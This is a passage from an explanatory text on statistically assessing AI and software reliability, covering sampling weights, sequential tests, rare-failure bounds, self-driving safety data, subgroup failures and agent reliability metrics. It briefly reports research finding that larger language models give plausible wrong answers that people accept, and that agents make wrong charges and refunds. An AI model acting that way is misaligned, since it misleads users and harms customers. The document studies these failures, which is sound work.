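The sample in the last row gives an estimate about as precise as one from 180 random labels. Without the weights, the roughly 19 failures in that sample would nearly double the estimated failure rate. If confidence predicts failure poorly, the weighted estimate is still unbiased but may be less precise than one from a random sample.

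Active sampling takes this further by giving each case its own chance π of selection, usually higher where the model seems likely to fail. With N target cases, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ f_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the labelled cases and f_i is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A failure that had a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten failures.

Every case needs a reasonable minimum chance of selection, because very small chances make the estimate unstable. If the assessor gives confident cases only a 1 in 1,000 chance, a single failure among those selected counts as 1,000 failures, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate for 10,000 cases. A chance of zero is worse, because the assessor would never find confident errors, which ATC also misses.

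### Monitoring after release

An estimate made at release becomes outdated as users and data change, so the operator has to keep labelling. But repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If an operator tests a fresh sample every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

Sequential tests allow the operator to check after every label without this problem. One way to build them is to treat the test as a series of bets against the claim that the system meets its requirement. For the billing service, the claim is that no more than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 5%:

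1. Start with an imaginary capital of 1.
2. Label randomly chosen conversations one by one. After a failure, multiply the capital by 5/2.5, or 2. After a pass, multiply it by 95/97.5, or about 0.974.
3. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches 20.

If the failure probability is exactly 2.5%, the average multiplier is 0.025 × 2 + 0.975 × 0.974, which equals 1, so the bets are fair. If it is lower, the capital tends to shrink. A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 states that the chance of such a capital ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting lasts. The operator can therefore look at the result at any time. A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay:

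| Alarm level | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Average labels needed if p = 5% | Average labels needed if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | about 325 | about 70 |
| 100 | at most 1% | about 485 | about 105 |

At 20 labelled conversations a day, collecting 325 labels takes more than two weeks. If the failure probability rises only to 3%, the capital tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. Bets designed to detect a rise to 3% would eventually trigger the alarm, but would take longer to do so after a large deterioration.

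*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses betting to test whether one language model is more accurate than another, and adds unlabelled data to the bets. Its experiments compare models with similar accuracy on mathematics problems, because ordinary tests already detect large differences quickly.

A long period of good service can also delay the alarm. If the billing service fails 1% of the time over its first 1,000 labelled conversations, the capital will typically fall below a hundred-millionth. If the failure rate then rises to 5%, it will take about 2,200 more labels to trigger the alarm. The usual remedy is the CUSUM chart of 1954, which resets the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

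With resetting, the system will eventually raise a false alarm, but with an alarm level of 1,000, this takes at least 1,000 labels on average while the service meets its requirement. Detecting a rise to 5% then takes at most about 720 labels on average, and detecting a rise to 10% at most about 160, no matter how long the service met its requirement beforehand.

Some labels also arrive late. Leest and colleagues note that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan, and no statistical test can shorten that wait. They add that engineers often watch for changes in the input data instead, although these changes are only weakly related to drops in performance.

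### When to act without labels

Label-free estimates are most useful for decisions that are easy to reverse. If confidence drops after a software update, an operator can send more cases to human reviewers, return to the previous version or label more cases that day. A false alarm creates some extra work, but waiting for labels could do much more harm.

Using such an estimate to approve a system requires stronger evidence. The assessor should have labelled results from earlier shifts of the same kind, and the estimate should exceed the required accuracy by more than the largest estimation error in those results. Suppose a hospital requires 80% accuracy, ATC predicts 93%, and its predictions at ten similar hospitals were never off by more than 4 points. A supervised trial is then reasonable while doctors confirm the first diagnoses. The same record could not support the billing company's limit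 of 2.5%, because an error of 4 points is larger than the limit.

Evaluators should always collect new labels when there are new groups of users, new kinds of task or changes in the right answers, whatever the estimated accuracy. They should also continue routine random labelling when the estimate is stable, because a model can apply an outdated rule with the same confidence as before.

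## Showing that failures are very rare

The billing company needs 119 conversations without a serious failure to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur less than 2.5% of the time. Reactors, aircraft and cars have to meet far stricter limits. A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests, so the strictest limits require more tests than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

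After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a system that passes n independent tests without a failure has a failure rate p below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100 passes, this bound is 3%, close to the exact bound of 2.95%. Showing that p is below a given limit L takes about 3/L tests with no failures. One failure raises the 3 to 4.74, and two failures raise it to 6.30.

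| Limit | Needed with no failure | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 tests | about 4,740 tests |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 tests | about 47,400 tests |
| 1 per billion hours | about 3 billion hours (340,000 years) | about 4.7 billion hours (540,000 years) |

As with the billing service, the shortest test rejects many good systems. A system whose true failure probability is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74%.

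Judging the outcomes may take more work than running the tests. If a person needs five minutes to assess a conversation, 29,956 conversations take about 2,500 hours. A model could judge them instead, but if it catches only half of all failures, n tests with no recorded failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it also wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, people will have about 30 false alarms to review.

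### Why testing cannot certify life-critical software

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that aircraft control software needs. In their example, a program is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies side by side would shorten the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

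Debugging does not shorten the required testing time enough to make it practical. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement seen as testers remove faults. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to the logarithms of the results implies that each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value. At ten inputs a second, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years. For the experiment's other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

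Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

Littlewood adds an objection to growth models that applies even to modest requirements. A repair may introduce a new fault, and the earlier test results put no limit on how much harm that fault could do. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the tests run since the last repair. Under this approach, a company that retrains its model after every failure can't count any of the tests it ran before the latest retraining.

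Littlewood and Strigini studied in 1993 whether other evidence could make up for the missing tests, and Littlewood reports that failure-free operation supports only fairly modest claims over any feasible period. A Bayesian example shows why. Suppose an assessor considers it equally likely that a program fails once in a billion hours or once in a million hours. At the lower rate, the program would almost certainly run for 10,000 hours without failing, but at the higher rate it would still have a 99% chance of doing so. A successful test therefore raises the assessor's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 50.2%. Reaching 95% would take about 2.9 million hours without a failure.

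An assessor who is highly confident after a short test that failures are very rare must have been nearly as confident before it. That confidence could come from a careful design process, a mathematical proof or the record of similar programs. But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and very few programs have run long enough to demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Prior evidence can add a great deal to a claim of one failure in a thousand demands, because similar programs may have run long enough to support it, but it adds much less to a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

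### Where the numbers are within reach

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their requirement of one in a billion would take 16 days instead of a million years. They warn that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and that checking the answer also takes time.

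Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that such cases are common enough to matter. If 4.61 million representative tests all pass, we can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below one in a million. (The multiplier is 4.61 instead of the 3 in the rule of three because the confidence level is higher.) Ashmore's team at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tested a control algorithm at 320 cases per second on each processor core, including the time to check the answers. At that speed, one core would finish 4.61 million tests in four hours.

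Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input, which makes statistical inference unnecessary. For example, a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has 2^27 (about 134 million) possible inputs, and a 32-core computer could try them all in under four hours.

Ashmore also explains why a rough number is better than none. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if its software and a mechanical backup both fail. The failure rate is 1 in 100 for the backup and 1 in 100,000 for C. Engineers often enter a failure rate of practically zero for software, which makes C look like the main risk. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and the backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C, so engineers who worked on C would have been improving the wrong part.

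Ashmore disagrees with Butler and Finelli less than their titles suggest. Ashmore concedes that the same argument would require 4.61 million hours of testing for software that runs continuously, which is barely plausible. The method also requires an automatic oracle and test cases that match actual use. A control algorithm with a formal specification can meet both conditions. A language model that gives advice in free text usually has no such oracle, and nobody can list all its inputs.

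### How many miles without a death?

A large fleet of cars accumulates experience quickly, but fatal crashes are rare. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

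A fleet that does cause some deaths needs far more miles. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, in which the fleet would cause about 96 deaths. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is a separate task. Write H for the human death rate per mile and λ for the fleet's true rate. In Kalra and Paddock's test, the fleet passes if the upper confidence bound on its rate, from the normal approximation, is below H. At the expected number of deaths, this happens once the mileage reaches

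n = λ · (1.645 / (H − λ))²

If λ is 20% below H, n is about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) and others cite this as RAND's figure for a 20% improvement, but passing the test shows only that the fleet's death rate is below the human rate. The fleet also has only about an even chance of passing. Over 5 billion miles it would cause 43 deaths on average, compared with 54 for human drivers, and it passes only if it causes no more than about 43. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

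*Automated Driving System Safety* also objects that the normal approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few. At 43 deaths the error is small, since human drivers would do at least as well by luck about 7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The error is serious with one death, because the approximation would count a fleet with a single death in 243 million miles as safer than human drivers, who would do at least as well by luck 26% of the time. The 275 million figure avoids this problem because it comes from the exact formula.

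### What Waymo's record can support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets, regardless of who was at fault. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from the published percentages. The last column is a one-sided 95% bound that treats the human rate as exact.

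| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, relative to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 20% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 22% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 13% |

All three outcomes happen often enough among human drivers to support a conclusion. Three serious crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's rate precisely, but they are enough to show that it is far below a rate that would have produced 58. Kalra and Paddock had expected that a few million miles could be enough for such comparisons of injuries, though not of deaths.

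Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 10, 3.6 and 1.9. If Waymo were exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance of having none would be below one in 10,000 in Los Angeles, about 3% in Austin and 15% in Atlanta. The Austin result is therefore just strong enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and the Atlanta result supports no conclusion.

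Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it covers motorways and all types of vehicle. The large reduction in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, unless the remaining crashes are unusually deadly.

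The comparison also depends on the human figures. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because it assumes that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results therefore provide little evidence about other roads. They also combine many versions of the software.

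Developers have also counted disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over from the car. These are much more frequent than crashes, but *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating a falling rate as evidence of safety. A driver who has come to trust the car may fail to take over when necessary, which is more dangerous even though it lowers the count.

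### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. A Bayesian prior could include this knowledge, but few people can defend every detail of a probability distribution for a failure rate that nobody has observed.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids inventing those details. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to cars as follows:

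1. Choose the claim, for example that the probability of a death per mile is at most p, the human rate of 1.09 in 100 million.
2. State only the prior belief that the evidence supports. Here it is a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε, which is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The evidence might be simulations, or checks of a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop.
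3. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with this belief, and find the one that gives the claim the least support after the test.
4. Update that worst prior with the test results, and report the resulting confidence.

If n miles pass without a death, the worst prior has only two possible values. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because the least safe of the good cars is the least likely to have a perfect record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because the safest of the unacceptable cars is the most likely to have one. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence in the claim is at least

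θ(1 − ε)^n / [ θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[ 19(1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

With 90% prior confidence (θ) that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough, which is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 10%, the number rises to 476 million. The method requires fewer miles than theirs only if θ is above about 49%, and it requires no driving at all if θ is 95%. It therefore guards against optimism in the shape of the prior but not in θ. Being 90% sure that an untried car is that safe is a strong belief, and a regulator should examine the evidence for it as closely as the driving record.

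However many miles the cars drive, the method cannot support a claim that their failure rate is below ε, because the prior belief gives no reason to expect a lower rate.

### After a death, an update or a move

After a death, the worst prior becomes one in which a good car almost never kills anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death probability below 10^−15 per mile, because tyres and engines can always fail. With one death and 90% prior confidence, showing a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. Much of the difference comes from the assumed minimum. Raising it to 10^−12 would cut the required distance to about 2.2 billion miles, although no one could tell the two minimums apart by road testing.

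Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then moves to another city or receives new software. The further miles it needs depend on how confident the assessor is that the change has not made it less safe:

| Confidence that the change did no harm | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In the last case, the car needs more miles after the change than it needed originally. The worst prior assigns a 20% chance that the car was almost perfect before the change and unacceptable after it, and the earlier miles cannot reduce that chance. An assessor with separate evidence about the new version may do better to start a new assessment.

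One response is to expand a fleet in stages. Bishop and colleagues proposed using conservative inference to set a lower bound on the chance of no failure over a limited future period. The operator starts with few cars, which limits the possible harm while the evidence is weak, and adds more as the failure-free record grows. This manages the risk of early use, but the fleet must still drive the miles needed to show that failures are very rare.

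### When the log omits the type of failure

An estimate is conservative only with respect to the data that the assessor puts into the calculation. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine what happens when a log records that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and the claim concerns the total probability of the two kinds of failure.

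If the monitor has never failed, ignoring the type of failure makes no difference. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who considers the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. Under the first assessor's worst prior, a good monitor almost never makes the kind of error that just occurred, so the error is strong evidence that the monitor is not good.

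That example is extreme. By the paper's formulas, the gap stays small as long as the number of decisions is well below nine billion, the inverse of the monitor's target failure probability. But the first assessor's result also assumes a tiny minimum probability for each type of error. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total probability of error, a single failure reduces the confidence to zero, and no amount of testing can restore it. Assessors should therefore record the type of every failure and report how much the result depends on minimums that nobody can measure.

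Salako and Muhammad also allow for doubt about whether the monitor's decisions are independent. Confidence grows at first with the number of failure-free decisions, but if any of this doubt remains, confidence eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure may mean only that the car has been driving in easy conditions.

### Testing the cases most likely to fail

Importance sampling, the weighting method that corrects for covariate shift, can also reduce the number of tests. The tester chooses failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then multiplies each failure by

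w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

before averaging over all tests. Here P(x) is the probability of demand x in use, and Q(x) is the probability that the tester chooses it.

Suppose one drive in 10,000 meets both fog and low sun, and a car's detector fails on 1% of such drives. This combination then accounts for one failure per million drives. If a tester runs 10,000 simulated drives and includes both conditions in half of them, about 50 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Random testing would need 50 million drives to produce as many failures.

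The estimate also assumes that the tester knows which conditions cause failures. In the example, the other 5,000 drives had no failures, which shows only that the detector fails on less than 0.06% of ordinary drives. That bound is 600 times the estimate, so a rare fault in good weather could account for most of the true failure probability without appearing in the test. The tester must also know how often fog and low sun coincide, because the estimate is proportional to that frequency.

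Rare-event simulation can help when failures develop gradually. In one method, called splitting, the tester divides the path to a collision into stages, such as coming within ten metres of an obstacle, then within five. The simulator saves the runs that reach one stage and restarts from them many times with new random events. The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next:

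p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

If there are six stages and a tenth of runs pass each one, the failure probability p is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 23% in the ideal case. Reaching the same precision with ordinary runs would take about 18.5 million of them. The method assumes that dangerous runs pass through the chosen stages, but a run in which a detector suddenly misses a pedestrian may fail without passing through them.

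Both methods usually rely on a simulator, and both can give a precise but wrong estimate if the simulator doesn't match real conditions. Salako and Muhammad note that approaches of this kind typically require complete priors, detailed data or validated simulation models. A tester can check the sampling method by using it on a failure common enough to count and comparing its estimate with the result of a long random run. Checking the simulator requires real failures, which are rare, and that is why the tester needed a simulator.

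### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

A language model may have a small probability of giving a harmful answer to almost any request, and a much larger probability for a few requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probabilities among many more requests. For each request, the evaluator estimates this probability either by repeated sampling or from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a specified harmful answer. The second method can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

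The method converts each q into the score −ln(−ln q). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the share of requests above a high score often falls exponentially as the score rises. The evaluator fits this relation to the highest scores in the test and extends it. Suppose that 1 in 100 requests has a q above one in a billion, and 1 in 1,000 has a q above one in a million. Each tenfold step then multiplies ln q by two thirds:

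| Share of requests | Their q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0000001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly produce no harmful answer, yet by the forecast, the worst of a million requests may produce one about 1.7% of the time. The paper compared such forecasts with results from larger sets of requests and reports that they could predict the emergence of behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests. This supports the method for requests like those in the test. However, the method cannot reveal an isolated fault, such as an unusual phrase that always triggers a harmful answer, if nothing in the test resembles that phrase.

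Another approach estimates the probability of a rare output from the model's internal scores. Before producing a word, a language model gives every candidate word a score, and a word that it never produced in the test may still have come close. Suppose an unwanted word's score is on average 10 points below the best score among the other words, and this gap has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the unwanted word gets the top score only when the gap is at least five standard deviations smaller than average, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. But if the true standard deviation is 2.2, the probability is almost ten times as high. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the far end of the distribution, which measurements near the middle don't test.

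*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this kind of extrapolation with importance sampling on small language models, where very large random samples could supply the true probabilities. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling with the same amount of computing, and importance sampling did best. The rare events were single words on precisely defined sets of inputs. Neither result yet extends to failures such as bad advice in a billing dispute, which can't be identified by a single word and have no exact input distribution.

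## What an average accuracy leaves out

A low average failure rate limits how badly a system can do on any large group of inputs. Write e for the overall failure rate, a for the share of inputs that belong to a group, and q for the failure rate within the group. The group's failures are part of the total, so a × q cannot exceed e, and

q ≤ e / a

A system with 99% accuracy has an e of 1%, which gives these limits:

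| Group's share of inputs | Highest possible failure rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

The bound holds for every group, including groups nobody has thought of. It applies only to the mix of inputs that e describes, and e must be the true failure rate or an upper bound on it. If the billing company has shown only that serious failures occur in less than 2.5% of conversations, a group with a tenth of the conversations could still have a failure rate of almost 25%.

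Protecting small groups through the average alone requires a lot of testing. Suppose the company wants a failure rate below 5% in every group that makes up at least 1% of its customers. The overall rate would have to be below 0.05%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 conversations without a failure. Testing one such group directly takes only 59 conversations without a failure, but the company can do this only for groups it can identify.

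### Groups that nobody labelled

The best-known early example of a hidden group comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model built to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.87 overall at telling ill patients from healthy ones, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A warning matters most for patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet. The dataset had no label for drains, so the researchers found the problem only by going back to the images.

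Even when the labels exist, average accuracy can hide a very large gap between groups. In 2020, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. It was right 94.8% of the time overall but only 41.1% of the time on blond men, who make up about 1% of the photographs. With an overall failure rate of 5.2%, the bound places no limit on the failure rate of a group this small. Training the classifier to do well on its worst group raised that group's accuracy to about 88% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

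Newer models have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang et al., 2025) used five datasets from around the world to test models that learn from X-rays and their written reports. The models matched experts on average, but they missed disease more often than radiologists did in groups such as women and Black patients, and most often in Black women.

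An assessor who compares many groups may find one that looks weak only by chance. Suppose the assessor divides test cases into 20 groups of 100, and the system's true failure rate is 5% in every group. There is a 44% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 10% or more. The assessor should therefore confirm any weak group on new cases before acting on it.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

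Two models with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs. If each fails on 1% of inputs, they can give different answers on at most 2%, so an ordinary test will hardly distinguish them. Suppose 1% of a help desk's questions are about deceased customers. One model fails on all of these questions, while the other fails on 1% of questions of every kind. At a branch where a tenth of the questions are about deceased customers, the first model fails at least 10% of the time, while the second still fails 1% of the time.

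In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) showed how much such models can differ. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

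D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the problem underspecification in 2020, after finding it in image recognition, medical imaging and language processing. Many different models can fit the training data and score equally well on the test, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. This is consistent with the straight-line relation between source and target accuracy, because that relation concerns averages, and two models with the same average can still make errors on different people. A supplier who retrains a model and sees the same accuracy should therefore repeat the tests on each important group.

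### Failures that confidence can anticipate

A failure does less damage if the system or its user can predict it. This requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated without it. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in this example has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its answers tie.

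Suppose another model also answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but its confidence varies:

| Confidence | Questions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 |
| 90% | 150 | 15 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 |
| 20% | 50 | 40 |

This model is perfectly calibrated too, and its AUROC is 0.89. Its operator can have it answer only above a chosen confidence and pass the other questions to a person. The share of questions it still answers is its coverage, and the failure rate among those answers is its risk:

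| Answers only at or above | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 70% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 85% | 3.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 6.3% |
| No threshold | 100% | 10.0% |

Referring the least confident 15% of questions cuts the risk by almost two thirds. For the model that always reports 90% confidence, the risk stays at 10% whichever questions the operator refers. The method is limited because five wrong answers have 99% confidence, and no threshold in the table removes them. The risk at each threshold is also an average, so a hidden group may account for most of those five.

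Errors are not necessarily easier to notice in newer models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, meaning that the model declined or gave no real answer. Earlier models often avoided questions. Larger models, and those with more training to follow instructions, were right more often but also gave plausible wrong answers much more often. Human checkers frequently accepted these wrong answers. The researchers found no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could rely on the models' answers.

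Accuracy and trustworthiness can move in opposite directions. Suppose an old model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. A new one gets 70 right and 28 wrong, and declines two. Accuracy has risen by ten points, but the share of attempted answers that are wrong has doubled, from 14% to 29%. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now old, and current ones may decline more sensibly, but the reason for counting wrong answers and refusals separately applies to any model.

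### A guarantee that is also an average

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a guarantee without assuming that the confidence is calibrated. The model gives a set of possible answers, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the model did not see in training, for example 99.
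2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and take number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases this is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than that value.

The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be large.

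The 90% is an average over inputs, so it has the same weakness as an average accuracy. The sets could contain the right answer for 98% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of patients, and for only 58% in the remaining fifth. By the subgroup bound with e equal to 10%, a group with less than a tenth of the cases might never get a set that contains the right answer. The error rate can also vary with the size of the set. If half the sets list every possible answer, they are always right, and the other half could each list a single answer and be wrong 20% of the time.

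An assessor who knows the groups can carry out the steps separately in each one, which gives every group its own 90% guarantee. This takes at least nine labelled cases per group, or at least 99 for a 99% guarantee. When inputs rarely repeat, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual input without making further assumptions or giving sets too large to be useful.

### Twelve metrics for agents

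Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure what average accuracy leaves out for AI agents, using twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
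| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and similar quantities vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | The same ratio when the instructions have different wording |
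| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| | Discrimination | AUROC |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks with violations |

The overall score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

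The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench. According to the paper, each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, failed tool calls, and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

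The results differed by dimension:

- Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so.
- Robustness to faults and changed formats was close to its maximum for most models. Rewording the instructions did more damage, and how much depended on the model.
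- Calibration improved clearly in recent models, with Anthropic's among the best. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, referring low-confidence tasks to a person would have helped with only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly.
- Safety improved, as recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

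Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, lists the same 15 agents as the study, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Three agents show how the metrics can diverge. Their figures on the 26 airline tasks come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

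| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Harm | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Overall score | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

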